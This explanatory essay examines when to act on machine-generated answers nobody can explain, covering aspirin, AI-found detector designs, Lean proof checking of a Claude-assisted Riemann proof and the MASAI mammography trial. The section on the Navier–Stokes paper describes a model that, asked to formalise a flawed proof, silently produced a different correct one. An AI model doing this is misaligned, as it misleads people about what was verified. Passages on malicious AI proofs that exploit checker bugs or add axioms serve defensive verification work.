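# Acting on machine-generated answers that nobody can explain

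## What can be unknown about an answer that works

An unexplained answer is a result, design or recommendation for which nobody can say why it is true or why it works. Such answers existed before computers. Doctors recommended aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it brought down a fever. Now a program can search through far more candidates than people could and return one that scores well, and the people who run the program may be unable to explain the score. Anyone deciding whether to act on the answer must judge how much the missing explanation matters.

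Suppose a machine proposes a climate intervention that cools the planet in every simulation scientists run, but no scientist can explain why. Should anyone use it?

In this case, people may not know how the machine reached its proposal, why the intervention cools the simulated planet, or whether it would cool the real one. Much confused argument about "black boxes" comes from treating these three unknowns as one.

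### Route, mechanism and effect

The route to an answer here means the steps by which a person or a machine arrives at it. The mechanism is the chain of causes by which an intervention produces its effect. Mathematics has no causes, so the counterpart of a mechanism there is the reason a statement is true. The effect is what the intervention does, if anything.

Aspirin is the standard example of a known effect with an unknown mechanism. *The 125th Anniversary of Aspirin* (Werz, Stettler and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Bayer laboratory first made the pure, stable compound in 1897 and that Bayer put it on sale in 1899. It quickly became known as a remedy for pain and fever, but people bought it for 72 years before anyone knew how it worked. The pharmacologist John Vane found in 1971 that aspirin blocks the formation of prostaglandins, hormone-like substances involved in pain, fever and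 inflammation, according to NobelPrize.org's profile *John R. Vane*. When Vane shared the Nobel Prize in 1982, Bengt Pernow credited him in his *Award ceremony speech* with explaining how "this most widely used medicine in the world" works.

They could still know aspirin's effect, because a trial can measure what a drug does without explaining how. In one trial that Werz and colleagues describe, Bachert and colleagues gave 392 adults with feverish respiratory infections a single dose of aspirin, paracetamol or a placebo, and followed their fevers for six hours. Aspirin lowered fever significantly more than the placebo did, and 1,000 milligrams lowered it more than 500. The comparison doesn't require knowing about prostaglandins, so a doctor in 1910 could have made it with a thermometer and dummy tablets. People who took aspirin in 1910 had weaker evidence. They relied mostly on the common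 experience that fevers fell after a dose, but fevers also fall by themselves.

Aspirin is also an example of the reverse case, in which researchers can explain in some detail how a drug might help but don't know whether it does. Aspirin disables a known enzyme, which keeps platelets, the particles in blood that form clots, from clumping together. Platelets also play a part in sepsis, a dangerous reaction of the body to infection, so aspirin might be expected to help there. Werz and colleagues, three of whom work for Bayer, report a retrospective study of about 1.8 million hospital admissions for sepsis in which 7.3% of the patients on aspirin died, against 10.1% of the rest. But patients who take aspirin may differ from other patients in many ways. When Eisen and colleagues randomly assigned 16,703 healthy people aged 70 or over to low-dose aspirin or a placebo, aspirin reduced neither deaths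 nor hospital admissions associated with sepsis. That trial doesn't settle the question either, because only 1.2% of each group died of sepsis, which makes a difference hard to detect.

In both of these cases, chemists knew how they had made the compound. A search for better gravitational-wave detectors is good evidence that people could likewise read a machine's program and still not understand how its answers work.

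Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time. The LIGO detectors in the United States look for them by splitting laser light, sending it down two arms four kilometres long and recombining it. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly, which alters the recombined light. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched by computer for better layouts. Their template is a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable settings such as distances, laser power and the share of light that each mirror lets through. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings, and different choices produce very different instruments, including Voyager, a next-generation design for LIGO. The program starts from a pool of thousands of designs, many with random settings. It runs a thousand searches in parallel, each making small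 changes to the settings to raise the calculated sensitivity, and replaces a design in the pool whenever a search finds a better one. A separate routine removes parts that make no difference.

After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the team had 50 designs that outperformed Voyager. The comparison was fair because they had first tuned Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies, so a design that still beat it had to have a new layout. The method, which Krenn and colleagues call artificial intelligence, is at its core a search by ordinary numerical optimisation, and they state how it works. Even so, the designs from early runs, in which the program could use thousands of elements, "were really not comprehensible by people", Adhikari told Quanta Magazine.

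The team later figured out how several of the best designs work by reducing them to their essential parts. Most of the designs they examined share a trick. In LIGO, a single laser feeds a beam splitter, which divides the light between the arms. In the new layouts, a separate laser feeds each arm, and a beam splitter with two outputs sits where the arms meet. If the lasers run exactly out of step, the plain laser light has opposite signs at the two outputs, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror over one output then makes the plain light cancel and the signal add up at the other.

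Someone could have followed every step of the search without learning any of this. The program changed some numbers, recalculated the sensitivity, and kept the change if the sensitivity went up. Those steps show why it returned this design rather than another, but people had to work out separately, from the physics of light, why the design is sensitive.

Krenn and colleagues computed every gain with a simulator and did not build a detector. They report that the search often returned pathological designs when they calculated the sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies. Mirrors and lasers are much simpler to simulate than a planet, but even here the results depended on how many frequencies the simulation covered.

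Sometimes, too, the only unknown is how the answer was reached. A crossword solver may not know how a word came to mind but can still show from the clue why it fits.

The climate case is defined so that nobody knows the mechanism. Even if scientists could inspect how the machine reached its answer, as they can in the detector search, that would not help them explain why the planet cools. They have seen the effect only in simulations, and philosophers disagree about what kind of evidence a simulation provides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes several decades of movement between treating simulations as an extension of modelling and treating them as something like experiments. If simulations are a form of modelling, the simulated cooling follows from the equations scientists put in and is only as reliable as those equations. If they are more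 like experiments, scientists are still experimenting on a stand-in for the planet.

### Opaque to whom

Most philosophical discussion of opacity goes back to *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which defines a process as opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at t "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". These are, roughly, the elements that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

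This definition makes opacity a relation between a process, a person and a date, so the claim that a system is opaque is incomplete without the person and the date. The definition is also very strict, since one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. Humphreys holds that no human can examine and justify every element of the computation behind a simulation. By that standard, the climate simulations and the machine are both opaque. A scientist who rejects the proposal merely because an opaque process produced it would also have to reject the rest of computational climate science.

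Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know *and to understand* why its outcomes arise. The detector search seems to support his view, since a patient person might come to know each step of the search and still not understand the design. Beisbart's definition also allows for degrees of opacity, which is closer to how scientists talk.

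For someone with a decision to make, it helps to mark three degrees.

A process may be opaque to a layman. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow" opacity and gives the example of a bank whose system rejects a customer's credit card application. The customer cannot find out why, but the bank could if it wanted to, so the remedy is to ask the bank or compel it to answer.

Sometimes no current expert understands a process. Experts could not explain how the detector designs worked when the program first returned them, and they did not know how aspirin acted on the body until 1971. A decision-maker in this position has nobody to ask, but research may help, and they can weigh the drawbacks of waiting for it.

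Or a process may be opaque to any human at all, which is Humphreys's essential opacity with "human" in the place of X. Waiting then gains nothing, at least as far as human understanding goes. Often the obstacle is sheer quantity. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes an earlier book in which Humphreys imagines a computation slowed down until a person could, in principle, examine each step; it would then be transparent, and Humphreys concludes that the need for speed is the root of the trouble. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disagrees in part, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the person looking. (Müller has a category of "deep" opacity that sounds similar, but it concerns what future methods might extract from a set of data, which is a different problem.)

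"No scientist can say why" means that no current expert can explain the climate intervention, though humans might still be able to understand it. To experts at the time, something not yet explained looks much the same as something humans can never understand. A pharmacologist in 1950 could not have known that aspirin would be explained 21 years later, or that it would be explained at all.

### What can support an answer

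If nobody can explain an answer, there may still be good grounds for accepting it. Four kinds of support are worth keeping apart.

A proof derives the answer from stated assumptions, with each step following from earlier ones. It is the strongest support a claim can have, but it need not give any insight into why the claim is true. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and computer checks certified it within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no human yet fully understands the proof. For the climate, a proof could at most establish that the intervention cools a given model, because nobody can derive that the model matches the planet.

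A test tries out the answer itself and compares what happens with what should happen. Bachert's trial was a test. It supports the answer under the trial's conditions, and under other conditions only as far as they are similar in relevant ways.

A track record is a method's observed successes and failures on cases whose outcomes are known. Unlike a test, it concerns the source of an answer and not the particular answer. Durán discusses forensic experts who rely on face-detection software because it has identified the right suspects in the past. If the court has no independent check on the present identification, such as DNA, the experts' confidence rests on the earlier identifications. Durán's own position, computational reliabilism, is that belief in a computer's result can be justified if the process behind it is reliable, even when that process is opaque.

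An explanation gives a reason why the answer holds, and it is faithful if that reason is what actually makes the answer work, not just a plausible story. People can use a faithful explanation to work out what would change if conditions changed. For example, a pharmacologist who knows that aspirin acts by blocking prostaglandins can look for side effects wherever else prostaglandins act in the body, but a table of patients' temperatures would not tell her where to look.

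The climate proposal has very little of this. It has passed tests only on simulated planets. The machine may have a good record in other fields, but it has none with interventions on a real climate, because nobody has carried one out on its advice. Nobody has proved that the proposal would work on the real planet or explained why it would.

### Two positions

One view is that outcomes are what matter. If doctors had refused to recommend aspirin until someone could explain how it worked, many people would have stayed in pain, and the explanation would not have made the tablets work any better. Nor does an explanation guarantee that a treatment works, as the doubtful results in sepsis suggest. On this view, people should insist on good evidence of the effect. Once they have it, demanding reasons as well only adds delay, which is itself harmful as the climate warms.

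The opposing view is that acting without reasons is gambling, and with unknown odds. Every test leaves out some conditions that an intervention will meet in use. Concluding from "it cooled every simulated planet" that "it will cool this one" requires assuming that the real planet resembles the simulated ones in whatever respect makes the intervention work. Without a mechanism, nobody can say which respect that is. The objection also concerns what we owe other people. Müller points out that the demand for justification rises with the stakes and becomes extremely high in courts and in safety-critical work. Everyone on Earth would live with the results of a climate intervention, and anyone who asked for the reason behind it could be given only a list of simulations.

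The two camps can agree about aspirin. Doctors could try it on a few patients, watch them, and stop if it did harm, so evidence of its effect was easy to get and a mistake would do limited damage. The disagreement becomes serious when such a trial is impossible. This may be true of a climate intervention, because the only complete test is to carry it out.

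## Checking an answer without following how it was found

Some answers need no trial, because anyone can check them completely. The number 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not prime, since

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

A patient reader can check the multiplication with a pencil, but finding the two factors is far harder. Someone dividing by each prime in turn would try more than ten million of them before reaching the smaller factor, 193,707,721. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors in 1903, and according to a well-known story, he spent every Sunday for three years searching for them.

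Anyone can check Cole's factors by multiplying them, without repeating the Sundays he spent finding them. The product would be the same if he had guessed or stolen them. The factors are a certificate, which is extra information that lets anyone check an answer without repeating or following the search that found it. Because the check doesn't depend on where the answer came from, a machine that is wrong nine times in ten is still useful if people can discard every answer that fails.

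A certificate supports one particular claim. Cole's factors show that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but not that the factors themselves are prime. Proving that a number *is* prime takes a different kind of certificate, because a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself.

### How a proof checker works

For a theorem, the certificate is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof leaves for its readers to fill in, so a program can check it. But somebody has to write it in a language that the program can read. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians, and its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

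Lean has two layers. The outer layer is large, and it expands whatever shorthand the author writes into a complete proof. The inner layer, called the kernel, is small and does nothing except check complete proofs. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* illustrates the division with a miniature checker and the statement "for every x, x = x". In outline, the check goes like this:

1. The author states the goal, and the program stores it.
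2. The author gives two instructions. One is to take an arbitrary x, which leaves x = x to prove. The other is to apply the rule that anything equals itself.
3. The outer layer turns the instructions into a complete proof that spells out every use of a rule.
4. The kernel works out, rule by rule, which statement this proof establishes. The equality rule applied to x gives x = x, and because x was arbitrary, that gives "for every x, x = x".
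5. The kernel compares the result with the stored goal. They match, so it accepts the proof.

Suppose an author tries the same trick on the false statement "for every x and y, x = y". The equality rule still gives only x = x, which doesn't match x = y, so the kernel rejects the proof.

If the kernel works and its rules are sound, it won't accept a false statement, even if the outer layer has bugs or the author is a machine that mostly produces nonsense. The kernel's size matters because people can read a small program closely, and can rewrite it in another programming language and compare the results.

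### The four-colour theorem and "Simon says"

Mathematicians were arguing about proofs that nobody can follow long before Lean. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer verified that a map containing it could not be the smallest, which contradicts the supposition. The checking took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and no person could go through all of it by hand.

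The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof is something a mathematician can survey, that is, go through from beginning to end and find convincing. Nobody had surveyed the proof of the four-color theorem, so mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on a kind of experiment, a computer run. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then starts to announce results whose proofs he says he has verified but are too long to include. The other Martians accept these results too, under the heading "Simon says", because of his great prestige. Tymoczko doubted that appealing to a computer was very different from appealing to Simon.

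One reply is that people who check long proofs are also unreliable. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees studied it for four years and then declared themselves "99%" sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales responded by organising a formal proof, which he estimated took about 20 years of human work.

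I think the better reply, as a reader of Tymoczko might put it, is that Simon's colleagues had only his word.

Anyone can check a formal proof on their own computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed one for the four-colour theorem, which a general-purpose kernel can check. Appel and Haken's original computation was closer to Simon's case, because it relied on programs written for that one problem. Tymoczko was still right that belief in the theorem depends on certain computers having run properly. A person who knows only that the computers accepted the proof does not know why four colours are enough.

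### Certifying the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function turns one complex number into another, and the inputs where it equals zero are closely tied to how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and, in place of an ordinary paper, a Lean proof of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to his account, summarised in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the work began in earnest on 6 October and broke through on 15 November, when a combination of several mathematical methods succeeded. Alpöge set the direction, and Claude supplied important ideas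 near the end, some in areas that he admits he does not fully understand. He wrote that he was releasing a "complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint, 2026), so even he could not vouch for the proof by having followed it.

The certification came a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It applies four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the theorem mathematicians mean? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

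These questions call for more suspicion when a machine wrote the code. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class.

A valid proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement. Buzzard gives a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed even though it is false. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this statement, but a statement accidentally made too easy could have a valid proof.

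Alpöge could not make this mistake, because he used a definition already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before. Mathlib's version takes one line: if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1 (where zeta has no ordinary value), then the real part of s is 1/2. Few recent results are so easy to state. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

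The code might also have changed what the statement means, for instance by altering a definition in its 17 million lines. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that the Mathlib files used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

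Compiling the code excludes broken steps. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same raw proof file. But Lean code also compiles if its author writes "sorry" where a proof should go or declares a convenient new axiom. Sutherland therefore listed every axiom the proof depends on, and found only Lean's three standard ones. Roughly, they allow one to treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat things as equal after grouping them as equivalent. If Alpöge or Claude had left a gap or assumed the hypothesis, the list would have had a fourth entry.

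A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a bug, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any theorem. Volunteers therefore ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since two of them are unlikely to share a bug. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

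Building Lean code can run arbitrary commands, so malicious code could in principle tamper with the checker. The checkers worked from an exported file that contains the raw proof and nothing that can run.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool. Anyone who distrusts the company can use the files and commands he published to repeat the fastest check, which takes under four minutes on a large enough computer. His run of the official kernel on the export was unfinished when he updated his record on the evening of 20 November. The communities' statement the next day lists that kernel among the checkers that had checked the export.

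Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, but it leaves out the statement being proved and the definition of zeta it relies on, which people still have to read. Experts had vetted both. According to Xataka, Sutherland put the chance of something amiss at "approximately zero".

This is enough to act on for anyone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about what follows if it is, and those results no longer depend on an unproven assumption. Many mathematicians also want to understand the proof. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who called the computer "way pickier than I am" and expected the proof to satisfy him too, but said that he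 did not yet understand it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", International Business Times reports. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute calls the announcement historic but stands by the principles behind its rules, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding will be arduous. The delay is therefore not evidence that the institute doubts the proof.

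### A correct theorem beside a wrong proof

Alpöge released code without a paper. More often, an AI company releases both, and readers assume the paper is correct because the code has been checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of Clay's problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It released a paper arguing that a smooth flow can "blow up" in a finite time, along with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that they do not match.

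The first example is a toy theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Its written proof claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are non-negative in this range.

Both claims are false. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the claimed factorisation gives −1. The right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem is true.

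A user gave the wrong proof to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and asked for it in Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factorisation, which Lean correctly accepted. Someone who saw only the written proof and was told that the Lean version compiles would wrongly conclude that the written proof was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues describe a loop in which the model starts with a theorem stated in Lean and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof, and revises the draft until the checker accepts it. The checker tests only whether the draft proves the theorem, and nothing in the loop tests whether the draft follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the loop can end only when the model finds a different proof.

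Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6. It concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. An operator N measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. The lemma is about undoing N, that is, finding the function whose rate of change in that direction is F. This function is written N⁻¹F. The paper and the code each bound the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m, using the size of F and its derivatives:

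- The paper uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4.
- The closest Lean theorem uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

The Lean bound is weaker, because to use it one has to control one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Any such F is a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies k. Each bounded derivative of F forces the waves' coefficients to shrink by a further factor of about 1 + |k|. Undoing N can enlarge a coefficient by about the same factor, which uses up one of the extra derivatives. With four extra derivatives, three are left, so the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and in two dimensions their sum is finite. The paper's argument uses that sum, while the Lean proof uses a similar one with a fourth power, so it needs a fifth extra derivative.

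This may not affect the theorem. F is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order, and an argument with a derivative to spare can use the weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean never checked the paper's bound, so the compiled code is no evidence for it. They don't claim that four derivatives are too few, or that any other step in the paper is wrong. They find a larger gap in a bound on the fluid's pressure, where the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

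They also accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The dispute is about what supports the written argument. A mathematician who wants only the theorem can rely on the code, but one who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another problem has to check the paper as if no code existed.

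Sometimes the certificate does not cover the main theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of other mathematical papers in October, and Xena counts 290 results among them that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

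Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide, for any program, whether it will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it. Their result is about all possible texts, so people can still compare one paper with one piece of code. They do so in their own examples, though they call the work delicate and very time-consuming.

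This problem did not arise at first for the Riemann proof because there was no written version to compare with the code. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that mathematicians have since compressed the code to some 76,000 lines. Any account they write of why it works will need its own check.

### Proofs about models

Even when the proof and the statement are both right, a certificate covers only what is in the statement. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a programmer's attempt to break a version of zlib, a widely used file-compression tool, that its developers had verified in Lean. He ran it on inputs designed to make it fail. The verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to the results that jmason.ie (2026) quotes. He still found two bugs, both outside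 the proof. One allowed an attacker to disable the program, and no one had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was in the runtime, the underlying software that Lean programs need to run, which the proof assumes to be correct.

A proof about the climate would leave far more unchecked. Suppose the machine supplied a formal proof that its proposed intervention cools the planet. A kernel works from definitions and axioms, and Mathlib has no definition of the Earth, so the theorem would have to assume that the atmosphere obeys certain equations.

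Such a proof would be useful because it could cover every starting condition in some range, including ones nobody thought to simulate. It could also rule out errors from calculating too coarsely, like the pathological detector designs that appeared when Krenn and colleagues used too few frequencies. But it would apply only to the model, and would not show that the model describes the real system accurately.

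The machine could try to close the gap by adding an axiom that the real atmosphere obeys the equations. The kernel would accept the proof, and the list of axioms would have a fourth entry. Anyone who read the list could see that the conclusion depends on the new axiom, but no kernel could check whether that axiom is true. That evidence would have to come from measurements and statistical tests. Climate models, for example, use simplified formulas for clouds because many clouds are too small to simulate individually. If the cooling depends on one of those formulas and real clouds behave differently, the planet might not cool even though the proof contains no mistake.

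## Testing an answer that cannot be proved

When nobody can prove that an answer will hold in the real world, people can still test it. But any test covers a limited number of cases in particular conditions, and whoever acts on the result needs to know how far it applies to other cases and conditions.

### What random assignment does

In the hospital records that Werz and colleagues used, sepsis patients on aspirin died less often. The only reason may be that people who take aspirin every day see doctors more often, so these patients reached hospital sooner. Researchers can correct for differences like this if they have measured them, but not for a difference that nobody has thought of.

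Random assignment deals with all such rival explanations, known and unknown, at once. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, nothing about a patient can influence which group they end up in. The groups will still differ somewhat, but only by chance, and researchers can calculate how much difference chance is likely to produce.

In an invented example, eight people have a fever. Four of them, chosen at random, take a new drug, and the other four take dummy tablets. Six hours later, the four who took the drug have the four lowest temperatures. If the drug did nothing, the same four people would have had the lowest temperatures whichever tablets they took. There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, so the chance that all four of them would be given the drug is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%.

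That calculation depends only on how the experimenters drew the lots, not on what the drug is, how fevers work or who the patients are. A trial can therefore establish an effect without any theory to explain it.

A trial measures the average effect on its participants, so a treatment that helps most of them and harms a few can still show a benefit. The trial covers only the outcomes that someone recorded. The groups stay comparable only if the experimenters treat them alike after random assignment, which is one reason for the dummy tablets.

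### A trial of software that reads mammograms

Researchers in Sweden have used random assignment to test an opaque computer system. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening, and these specialists are in short supply, according to Lund University. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could take over part of the reading.

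The software, Transpara, is a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Such a program turns an image into a score through a long series of calculations, using numerical weights learned from examples. Anyone with access can look at the weights, but they don't explain why an image received a particular score. In the trial, one radiologist read the examinations that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

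Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual reading by two radiologists. They later excluded 19, which left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

An early analysis covered the first 80,033 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not fallen. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 with standard reading, with 44% less reading for the radiologists using the software.

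Some tumours would never have caused any harm, so finding more cancers is not always better. The number of cancers that screening misses is a more telling outcome. The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Gommers and colleagues define an interval cancer as one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

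Those rates correspond to about 82 women and 93 women. Two counts of this size typically differ by about 13 through luck alone, so a gap of 11 is no evidence that the software reduced interval cancers. The result is good evidence that the software did not increase them by much, which is what the researchers designed the trial to test. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes them as saying that the study was too small to show superiority. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, differed more clearly. It was 73.8% with standard reading, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and 6.7 percentage points higher with the software. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

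A screening programme can act on these results although nobody can say why a given mammogram scored 10. The trial did not test the software alone, because a radiologist read every examination, and it did not compare deaths from breast cancer. It also tested only version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers detected by screening, against 87.1% for the old one, and that the two did about equally well on interval cancers. The newer software is therefore probably no worse, but a hospital that installs it is relying on that weaker study as well as on the trial.

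### What a clean record excludes

Interval cancers affect one or two in every thousand women screened, so a trial this large has enough cases to count. A decision-maker may worry more about a failure that never appeared in testing.

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and that a failure in one case makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. It gets through one case with probability 1 − p, and through n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If n tests have produced no failures, high values of p are hard to believe, because they would make such a run very unlikely. The usual convention is to exclude every p that would give the run a chance of less than 5%. The borderline value satisfies

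(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, that limit is about 1%, and excluding a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If a harm had never occurred among the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI group, that would exclude only rates above about 1 in 17,700. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 299 successes and one failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1.6%.

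The 5% in this calculation is the chance that a system right at the limit would pass all the tests by luck. The chance that the tested system is worse than the limit is a different number, and calculating it also requires specifying how likely each failure rate was before any testing.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from the simplest assumption, that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. His rule for predicting the next result can be derived without calculus. We can model each trial as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeding if the number falls below a hidden threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the system succeeds 90% of the time. Laplace's assumption then means that the threshold is also drawn at random from between 0 and 1.

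The first 300 trials all succeed only if the threshold is the largest of 301 random numbers. Each of them is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance is 1/301. By the same reasoning, 600 trials all succeed with a chance of 1/601. If the first 300 have succeeded, then, the chance that the next 300 all succeed is

(1/601) ÷ (1/301) = 301/601,

or just over 50%. In general, after n successes, the chance of m more in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

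After 300 successes, this gives a probability of 301/302, or 99.7%, that the next trial will succeed. A patient who takes a tested drug once can therefore be almost certain that it will work, but a hospital that gives it to 300 more patients has only an even chance of seeing no failures.

Laplace starts from the rather odd assumption that a system which almost always fails is just as likely as one that almost never fails. Someone with good reasons for confidence before the tests should be more confident afterwards than the rule implies. But the extra confidence comes from those reasons, which the tests don't strengthen.

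Both rules also assume that nobody chose the system because it had passed these particular tests, and that the cases are independent. Checking a weather forecast at 300 neighbouring places on one hot afternoon may be closer to one independent test than to 300.

### Failures too rare to test for

For some systems, a failure rate of one in a million would be far too high. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that a computer system was that reliable. They point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, so the requirement is not absurdly strict.

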